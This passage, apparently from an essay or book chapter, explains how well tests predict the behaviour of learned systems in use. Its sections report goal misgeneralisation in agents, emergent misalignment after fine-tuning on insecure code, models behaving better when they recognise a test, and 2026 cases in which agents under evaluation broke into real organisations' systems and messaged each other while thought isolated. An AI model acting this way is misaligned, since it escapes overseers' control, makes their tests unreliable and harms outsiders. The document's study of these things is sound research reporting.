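| It is good at handing things over. | The test captures what matters in a handover, covers the relevant kinds of object and person, and counts the right things as success. |
| People should use it for this purpose. | The decision takes account of benefits and harms, is fair to different groups and has no bad wider effects. |

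The held-out test bound applies to the conclusion in the first row. Each later conclusion also depends on those above it, so weak evidence at one step weakens all the conclusions that follow. When Freiesleben and Zezulka apply their scheme to ImageNet, they find that the second step is weak, because accuracy drops sharply even after small changes to the data.

They also have doubts about the third. In the ImageNet competition, an answer counted as correct if the right label was among five guesses. A program that answered "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer got full marks. About a fifth of the images could plausibly have had more than one label, but the test accepted only one.

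The evidence that rankings hold up on new data is much better than the evidence that accuracy does, and Freiesleben and Zezulka think this is enough to justify using ImageNet to track progress. A ranking would also help the company decide which of two very different robots to develop further, provided that rankings are as stable for handovers as they have been for photographs. But the customer needs to know how often the robot will drop things in her kitchen, and she can't learn that from a ranking, because the best of ten robots may still drop too many mugs.

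Concluding from a poor score that no system could do better also requires additional assumptions. In a 2017 competition, researchers submitted 160 models that used survey data on more than 4,200 American families to predict how 15-year-olds and their households were doing. The best scores were 0.23 for whether a household had suffered material hardship and 0.19 for school grades, on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect.

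Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that this doesn't show that such outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The data contained nearly 13,000 facts about each family, but they covered few families and left out some relevant facts. When researchers later interviewed 40 of the families, they found a child whose grades were better than predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded. Similarly, if every robot the company trains drops mugs when the receiver has a tremor, the task may still be learnable from recordings that include what the sensors missed, such as whether the mug is slipping.

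## Experiments with agents and language models in new situations

A classifier that relies on a shortcut gives a wrong label, but an *agent*, a system that acts over many steps, can show goal misgeneralisation, like the robot that skilfully brings a toddler a knife. Researchers had discussed this problem since at least 2016, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated it in experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

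### The coin at the end of the level

The researchers used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and training makes the ones that led to reward more likely. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Software generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few of them, and it became good at crossing levels it had never seen. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

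No score from training could have revealed this beforehand. In every training level $\theta$ the coin was at the end, so any run that reached one reached the other. Let $V_{\text{coin}}$ be a policy's average reward if the points are for the coin, and $V_{\text{end}}$ its average reward if they are for the end of the level. Then for every policy $\pi$,

$$V_{\text{coin}}(\pi,\theta) = V_{\text{end}}(\pi,\theta).$$

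Any average or minimum of these scores is therefore also equal, as are the scores on held-back levels if the coin is at the end there too. This resembles the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found, except that their networks varied with the random seed, whereas Langosco and colleagues got the same unintended behaviour with several seeds. The training method evidently favoured "go right" over "go to the coin".

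A success rate can be misleading even after the coin has been moved. A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

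The agent's target is also hard to identify exactly. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was much higher near the end wall than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. They then made the wall permeable. If the actor had followed the critic's estimates, it would have stopped at the wall, but it kept going right and passed through in all 114 runs that reached it. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, and "the agent's goal" is shorthand for a pattern in its behaviour.

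Under one definition, a system shows goal misgeneralisation when it gets a low reward and its path is more probable if it is optimising some goal than if it is following a rule without one. In a small grid, researchers could calculate both probabilities. An agent that reliably walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that had only memorised a route and got stuck had a probability of 0.07. The calculation is infeasible for large environments.

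Putting the coin in random places in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In a maze with a piece of cheese near one corner, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a large region before the agent stopped using the corner as a guide. The amount of variety needed for one task therefore doesn't show how much another task will need.

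### Training on the levels that matter

If a few unusual levels can correct the agent, it would be useful to know how few are needed and whether a training method could find them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal there and score badly on the right one.

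Suppose a perfect score on any level is 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that does everything wrong on those levels lowers its average score by at most 0.01. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce such an agent.

The alternative is to train for low *regret*, which is the best achievable score on a level minus the agent's own. An adversary (a second program) looks for levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent then trains on those. An agent that pursues the wrong goal has high regret on distinguishing levels, so the adversary serves up more of them. The guarantee follows in three steps, provided that the agent can observe which level it is in:

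1. Some policy does as well as possible on every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero.
2. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of this, the agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on every level.
3. Its average regret is then at most $\varepsilon$ for any mix of these levels, including the mix it meets in use.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three simple mazes. In two of them, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, about 1% was enough. In one of the two harder mazes, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with less. The best combination succeeded at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But it relied on a program that calculated the highest possible score for each level, and most real tasks have no such program.

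In a maze where the agent collects keys to open chests, one method did worse than standard training when it used a more realistic estimate of regret. The estimate treated the highest score the agent had ever reached on a level as the best possible score. The agent rarely got good scores on the distinguishing levels by chance, so the method underestimated how badly the agent was doing there.

The theorem covers only levels that the adversary can reach and for which the reward is correct. It would cover the handover robot meeting a toddler only if the engineers had let the simulator vary the receiver's age and had scored a knife in a toddler's hand as a failure. They would not, however, have to guess how often toddlers should appear.

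### Predicting a goal from the training history

In the coin experiment, the researchers worked out the substitute goal afterwards. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such goals from the training alone. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had a second stage of training with a different object. They then put each agent in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded over 100 runs which object it reached first.

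Nothing in the training determined which of two objects an agent should choose, but each agent's choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young rated the objects for each agent, much as chess players are rated. Ratings based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Anyone who has seen an agent make many choices can therefore predict its other choices rather well.

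To predict choices without watching the agent at all, they assumed that training adds value to the features of the goal until the goal's total value reaches a fixed level. Suppose this level is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 0.5 each. If the agent then trains on a red cross, the cross already starts with 0.5 for being red, so the missing 0.5 is split between the two features:

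| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Both agents learned to reach red crosses, but the first is indifferent between a blue cross and a red ring, while the second prefers the ring. Brown and Young observed these effects in their real agents. Values from the first stage persisted, and a feature that both goals shared became stronger and hindered learning of the new feature. Their full model also estimates how easily the network learns each feature and how much training on one feature affects another.

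With 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents, the model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of cases, again excluding near-ties. Without the runs in which the agent reached neither object, the figure is 79.0%. Both figures come from the data used to fit the model, but it predicted almost as well on training histories held back from the fit, which is evidence against overfitting. Its prediction error, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, was 0.153 on those histories, compared with 0.151 on the full data and 0.368 for guessing. A version that used only the last stage of training did clearly worse, with an error of 0.207.

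I think this is the most encouraging result so far for forecasting behaviour in new situations, though the setting is very simple. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one random seed for each history, and they knew in advance that colour and shape were the features that mattered. Even knowing the relevant features doesn't tell us which one an agent will favour. In their mazes, shape usually counted for more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had used the same algorithm to train an agent to reach a yellow line. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so a rule of thumb taken from either experiment would have failed in the other.

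### Narrow training that changes conduct elsewhere

A language model has a much longer training history than a maze agent, and nobody has a list of the features it has learned. In work reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, Jan Betley and co-authors *fine-tuned* finished models, meaning that they trained them further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired an ordinary request for Python code with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. When the researchers then asked the models open-ended questions unrelated to code, some of the answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice, which nobody had trained the models to do. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

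On eight selected questions, such answers made up about 20% of GPT-4o's responses, about 50% of the newer GPT-4.1's and 4.7% of those from an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, repeated the procedure on the open model and found that 6.6% of its coherent answers were of this kind, with a margin of error that includes the original 4.7%. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the models behaved normally if the examples contained secure code, or if the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. These controls suggest that neither training on code nor flawed code in itself caused the change.

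Training on flawed data other than insecure code can also make a model misaligned on unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other fields, including health, law and mathematics. Incorrect answers in every field produced this misalignment, while correct answers in the same fields did not. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, a model asked for quick ways to make money suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer and no examples to copy.

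The usual explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of characters from the text they first train on. An answer with a hidden security flaw fits the rule "write flawed code when someone asks for code" and the rule "answer as a malicious character would" equally well. Fine-tuning that strengthens the second rule affects answers on every topic. To test this, Wang and colleagues separated the activity inside GPT-4o into many patterns and looked for those that had become stronger after fine-tuning. The pattern with the largest effect, which they interpreted as a "toxic persona", produced misaligned answers when added to the original model's activity and suppressed them when subtracted from the fine-tuned models' activity.

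Intervening on such a pattern during training gives less clear results. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removed a group of related patterns from one mid-sized model throughout its fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing an equally large random group changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the method did not separate that behaviour from the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model away from its persona pattern while training it on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%.

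They also found that the training technique matters. When they trained on insecure code, 3.4% of answers were misaligned if they saved computation by training only a small number of added weights, compared with 0.3% if they adjusted all the weights. But adjusting all the weights did produce a lot of misalignment when the training data was bad medical advice. So the persona account explains why a narrow lesson can spread, but we can't yet use it to predict from the training data alone whether it will.

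### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

Developers could respond by mixing harmless examples into the training data or by training on them at the end. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated such remedies and confirmed that the models then did well on the standard questions. They then asked the same questions in ways that resembled the harmful part of the training data.

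In one experiment, they mixed insecure code with harmless conversations and added an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text. These are the shares of misaligned answers from GPT-4o:

| Insecure code in the training data | Standard questions | With the Python format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |

A model trained on insecure code also continued to give misaligned answers to prompts with hints of code after further training on up to 10,000 harmless examples. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

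The researchers also had to correct one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code "for educational purposes" had seemed unaffected, but they gave misaligned answers when the question mentioned educational purposes. The company would face the same difficulty if a careless operator gave some of its demonstrations. A test in ordinary kitchens might go well, and the carelessness might reappear only in kitchens that resemble the operator's.

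*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tries to explain when a behaviour stays confined like this. It proposes that a model has a default character, and that a behaviour learned under another character spreads further the closer that character is to the default. In one test, researchers first trained a model to respond under the instruction for a "Competitor" character as it would by default. They then trained it under the same instruction to exploit loopholes in its tasks. Their measure of how narrowly the behaviour stayed with the character was 34.6 points without the first step and 2.0 with it.

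Where the spread is broad, it can be quite regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, a study from November 2026, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one field and measured how often they gave unsafe advice in others. They varied the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of unsafe answers in the training field and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another field, the results lay close to

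$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

the same kind of line that Miller and colleagues had found for the accuracy of classifiers. A line fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth with a median $R^2$ of 0.67, where 1 is perfect. For excessive flattery in place of unsafe advice, the figure was 0.94.

When changes to the usual training settings made models spread the behaviour less to other fields, it was mostly because the models had learned it less well. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers of a network made the spread increase less as the model learned the behaviour better, so a model could learn it in one field and carry less of it into others.

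Fitting the line for a new field requires test results from other models in that field. The method can therefore predict how a new model will do only in fields where other models have already been tested. Even in tested fields, it can go wrong. For one pair of fields, the slope $\beta$ was between 0.39 and 0.66 for four of the models but 0.16 for the fifth.

### Success in unfamiliar environments

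Broad generalisation is also well documented, so experiments designed to produce failures can give a lopsided impression. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI systems cope with novelty. The test places a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments, and the system has to learn how each one works by acting in it. People can solve all of them. The best score by an AI model rose from 0.50% at the release to 62.7% in September 2026.

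OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the later figure with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which used memory features that OpenAI had designed. The standard figure is the one to compare with earlier scores. Both figures refute the claim that learned systems can only repeat what they did in training, at least if this means that they can solve only the particular environments they solved in training.

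Sceptics reply that a large enough training set makes new cases familiar, and this sometimes happens. After a model has trained on thousands of games, the next game may contain little that is new to it, even if the exact layout is new. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, discuss a test called SCAN, in which a program translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Its designers randomly held back most of the 20,910 commands to see whether a program could understand new combinations. Even when they held back 98%, each simple command in the test also appeared in the training data about eight times on average, so a program could get those right without combining anything in a new way.

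The reply that the case must have been familiar explains some successes, but it can't be tested if every success counts as proof of familiarity. To test it, researchers must say in advance how they measure similarity and which cases are far from the training data. For ARC-AGI-3, an outsider would need to know what the developers trained on, and they don't publish that in full.

A user might also not care why a robot succeeds. Black and colleagues improved their household robot by training it in more places, and even if that worked because fewer homes were then unfamiliar, the robot still put the dishes in the sink. The reason matters when the user wants to know whether the robot will work somewhere else. A robot that copes because its training covered most kitchens may fail in a ship's galley, but there is more reason to expect success there if it copes by working out how an unfamiliar kitchen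 functions.

### Half the time and four times in five

An average score on new tasks also hides how reliability depends on the task. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses software tasks for which it knows or estimates how long a skilled person would need. It fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, then reads off the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In December 2025 METR put this "time horizon" at about 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For success four times in five, the same model's horizon was about 27 minutes. (METR has since revised its estimates, and newer models have much longer horizons.)

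Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% thus required tasks about eleven times shorter. On METR's type of curve, each elevenfold shortening multiplies the odds of success by four. The first raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. A second would raise them to 16:1, or 94%, for tasks of about two and a half minutes, and a third would give 98.5% for tasks of about 14 seconds. The last two figures are my extrapolation, and the real curve may well have a different shape at that end. But they show why a long horizon at 50% is little evidence that the home robot is reliable enough, since it needs to be right far more often than four times in five when it is holding a knife.

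Success half the time is very useful for some work. A programmer with a test that reliably detects wrong answers can discard the failures and ask again, though this helps only if the failures are partly random. A 50% success rate might mean that the model solves every task on half its attempts, or that it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, and a time horizon doesn't distinguish the two. The robot that succeeded with everyone except people with a tremor was like the second case. In longer tasks, early mistakes can also lead to situations in which further mistakes are more likely, as in the proofs about imitation learning.

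### Systems that can recognise a test

All the experiments so far use behaviour in a test as evidence about behaviour in use. That inference has an additional weakness when a system is capable enough to tell the two apart, because it might behave well whenever its situation looks like a test and badly when it doesn't.

Let $p$ be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it doesn't take its situation for a test, and suppose it never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a share $a$ of the tests and mistakes a share $b$ of real cases for tests, then

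$$\text{rate in tests} = (1-a)\,p, \qquad \text{rate in use} = (1-b)\,p.$$

With $p = 10\%$, $a = 90\%$ and $b = 5\%$, the model misbehaves in 1% of tests and 9.5% of real cases. A million tests would only establish the 1% more precisely. Goodman's second rule agreed with the intended one on every case in a set $S$ and differed elsewhere. It looked artificial because nobody expected a learner to represent $S$, but when $S$ is the set of tests, a model that can recognise tests can pick it out.

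There is evidence that current models, to some extent, behave differently when they think they are being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported on tests for covert rule-breaking. In some runs, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. How often they did so varied a good deal between models and tests. The models broke the rules less when they regarded the situation as a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness was part of the reason. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, have since described later models making similar remarks.

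Such counts are hard to interpret. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, which would make the true share higher. It may also write that something looks like a test and then act as it would have anyway. Models also do not always behave better when they think they are being tested. A model that mistakes real computers for part of an exercise may do things to them that it would otherwise avoid, and some of the unauthorised actions by agents in 2026 began during evaluations.

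The experiments by Dubiński and colleagues show that a model can behave differently in tests and in use without recognising that it is being tested. Their models reacted to a Python format or a mention of fishing, and the standard questions happened to contain neither. A model that does recognise tests reacts to features they share, such as invented company names or a temptation that is too convenient. Rewording the questions or adding more of the same kind doesn't remove these features.

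Developers can make their tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from records of real use. They can also borrow the method for estimating divergence and train a second program to tell test cases from real ones. If it succeeds, the model under test may be able to do the same, and the developers can look for the differences the second program used. If it fails, they have some evidence that the tests are realistic, but that evidence is weak if the model is better than the second program at spotting differences.

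## Records of learned systems in use

A company has to argue that its tests resemble use, however carefully it designs them. It does not have to argue this about what happens in a customer's kitchen, where the knives, the wet floor and the toddler are real. But the company cannot control which cases come up there. It may not know how many handovers took place, and it may hear of a failure only if somebody complains.

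### How much a clean record can show

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, independently of the other times. The probability of $n$ uses without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. A clean record rules out a failure rate at 95% confidence if so clean a record would have had at most a 5% chance at that rate. This gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

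because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. A thousand clean handovers therefore rule out a failure rate above 0.3%, which is much sharper than the 4.3-point margin from the general bound for held-back examples. But if the company wants to claim that the robot drops a knife at most once in a million handovers, it needs three million without a drop. If the robot drops one knife along the way, the requirement rises to 4.7 million, and after two drops it is 6.3 million.

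In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

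Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes much more driving. Chance variation in a count of $k$ deaths is about $\sqrt{k}$, so the margin at 95% confidence is $1.96\sqrt{k}$, which is 20% of $k$ when $k$ is about 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

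Some software has to fail far less often than a human driver. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered targets as low as one failure in a billion missions for computers that control aircraft and similar machines. Showing that a program meets a target of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take about 342,000 years with one copy of the program, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

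They also examined two possible ways round the problem. One uses reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but these models also turned out to need excessive testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and run them side by side. If two versions each fail in one run out of a thousand, and do so independently, they fail together in one run out of a million. But if half of each version's failures happen on runs where the other fails too, they fail together in one run out of 2,000. Engineers would again need a very large number of runs to find out which is true. The home robot's makers would face the same difficulty if they installed a second network to check the first and trained both on the same fifty kitchens.

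Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose that every failure rate seemed equally plausible before testing. After $t$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $s$ hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand is therefore one half. Someone with good independent reasons to expect high reliability, such as a very simple design, can start from a more favourable assumption, but most of their confidence then comes from those reasons rather than the record. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". A program may still meet the target even though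 nobody can show this by watching it run.

All these calculations treat $p$ as a fixed number. Strigini points out that the RAND argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used", in a message to a mailing list for safety engineers that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A software update changes the system, and a new city changes how people use it. Suppose one release of a car's software drives 250 million miles without a death and its successor drives 25 million. Together they reach 275 million, but the successor's own record rules out only rates above 12 deaths per 100 million miles, eleven times the human rate.

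Engineers can apply some of the earlier record to the new version if they have reason to think the update didn't change the relevant behaviour. With conventional software, they can sometimes point to the parts they didn't change. Retraining a network may change all its weights at once, and D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with nearly identical test scores can behave quite differently under stress tests. A company that updates its robots every month will have very little evidence from the current version alone.

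### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

The largest public record of this kind comes from Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes the following comparison in crashes per million miles, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
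| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND example, but the RAND figure applies only to a system that stays the same and has no deaths on its record. Waymo's total combines many software releases, and the company says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

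The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicles in the same counties. They exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ a good deal between districts. Waymo also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the difference about 74%, so the correction explains only a small part of the result. Waymo's researchers had set out the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles.

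The comparison with human drivers doesn't adjust for the time of day, because the available human mileage is a yearly average. None of the cities covered gets much snow. The human drivers include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the comparison is suitable for estimating how a city's crash rate changes when Waymo's cars replace average drivers. It is less useful to a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober, attentive taxi driver. Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data for a comparison with such drivers.

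An overall rate may also hide how much the evidence varies from place to place. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta or Austin, which the company reports as a 100% reduction in both cities. In Atlanta they had driven 8.6 million miles. At the human rate of 0.22 such crashes per million miles, the expected number is 1.9, and the chance of seeing none is about 15%, so the Atlanta record is compatible with cars that are no safer than human drivers. In Austin they had driven 21.1 million miles, the expected number is 3.6, and the chance of seeing none is under 3%. The reduction also depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

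An independent study reached a similar overall conclusion with older data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report much less serious crashes than ordinary drivers do, so the researchers first judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept about 22% of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation switched on. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles.

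According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), this rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample there was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo gives extra weight to the busier districts where human crash rates are high, so their percentages need not agree.

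The institute could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because the company voluntarily publishes its mileage. The same data contained 50 comparable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, two other makers of driverless cars. Neither company had published how far its cars drove without a driver, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate for either.

Monitoring of this kind measures how often something happened with the streets, weather and software of the time. Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software releases because there would be too few to judge each release separately. Pooling makes the average more precise, but the average then describes a mixture of systems, most of which are no longer in use.

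### The school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. American drivers must normally wait while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign. The cars slowed or stopped correctly but then set off again too early.

Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Its software includes features that keep the cars from obstructing buses and other vehicles with priority. In August 2025 the company released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved on to avoid blocking it. According to the report, the features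 were older than the update but caused this behaviour only after it.

The fault affected 3,067 vehicles. Waymo counted 12 police citations for it between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. It installed a correction in all the cars between 5 and 17 November and declared a formal recall in December. The school district in Austin had counted more incidents. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) records that an NHTSA official wrote to Waymo on 24 November about a letter from the district that listed 19.

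Waymo's cars had driven well over 56.7 million miles by then, with far fewer injuries than human drivers cause. That record couldn't have ruled out the fault, partly because most of the miles were driven with earlier software. It also counted crashes, so it didn't include cases where a car passed a school bus without hitting anyone.

The average injury rate might have stayed far below the human rate even if the cars had injured many children by illegally passing stopped school buses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car meets a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles, and that one illegal pass in a thousand injures a child. Per million miles, a car that ignored every school bus would make 100 illegal passes and cause 0.1 extra injury crashes. Its injury rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, still about 80% below the human rate.

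The fault was systematic because the same software repeated it in the same kind of situation. Three thousand copies of one program share every mistake, so their trips aren't independent in the way the $3/p$ rule requires. Human drivers have different habits, so one driver passing a bus doesn't make the others do it. The home robot that failed everyone with a tremor also had a systematic error.

The absence of collisions was also weak evidence that the behaviour was harmless. By January 2026 Waymo's cars had committed at least two dozen such violations in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If the violations were independent and equally dangerous, 24 violations without a collision would rule out only a risk above about 12% per violation.

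Waymo replied that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week and do better around buses than people do. It added that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. Waymo's two dozen can't be compared directly with that total, because there are far fewer Waymo cars than human drivers. A fair comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses each group met.

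At least four of the violations in CBS News's count came after the correction. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of those happened as early as May, the August update can't have caused them.

A later case had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, an employee who helps the cars interpret unclear situations, answered "No", and the car drove past. This account comes from the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus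 Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop.

Asking a person is a form of abstention, and here the software was right to ask but got a wrong answer. Any reliability estimate for such a system therefore has to account for errors by the people who help it. The incident would also look the same as the earlier ones in a list of violations, although changing the software that predicts other vehicles would not have prevented it.

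In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The eight months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. If Waymo published how many stopped school buses its cars had met in that time, the $3/p$ rule could give an upper limit on the failure rate.

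A single case report like these is enough to prove that a failure can happen. When investigators can reconstruct what went wrong, engineers can also learn from the report what to fix, which they cannot learn from an average. But case reports don't include how many times a failure could have happened, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The number of reports also depends on how hard people look. Austin's buses, for example, carry cameras that film every car that passes them.

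### AI agents that reached real systems

Several case reports from 2026 concern failures during tests. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during evaluations, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. After Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack, OpenAI reported that a group of its agents under evaluation had carried it out. METR investigated the case independently and found that agents the testers thought were isolated were exchanging messages with each other. In each case the testers wrongly believed that they had confined the models to an exercise. Their results therefore came from conditions they had not planned, and the harm fell on outsiders who had not agreed to take part. The disclosures show that such failures happen with current models under current precautions, but not how often, because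 no developer has published how many comparable evaluations ended without an incident.

### A sepsis alarm in hospitals

Hospitals offer a different kind of record, because they usually know how many patients they treated and what happened to them. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sold hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis and raised an alarm when the score was high. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although outsiders had published little about how well it worked.

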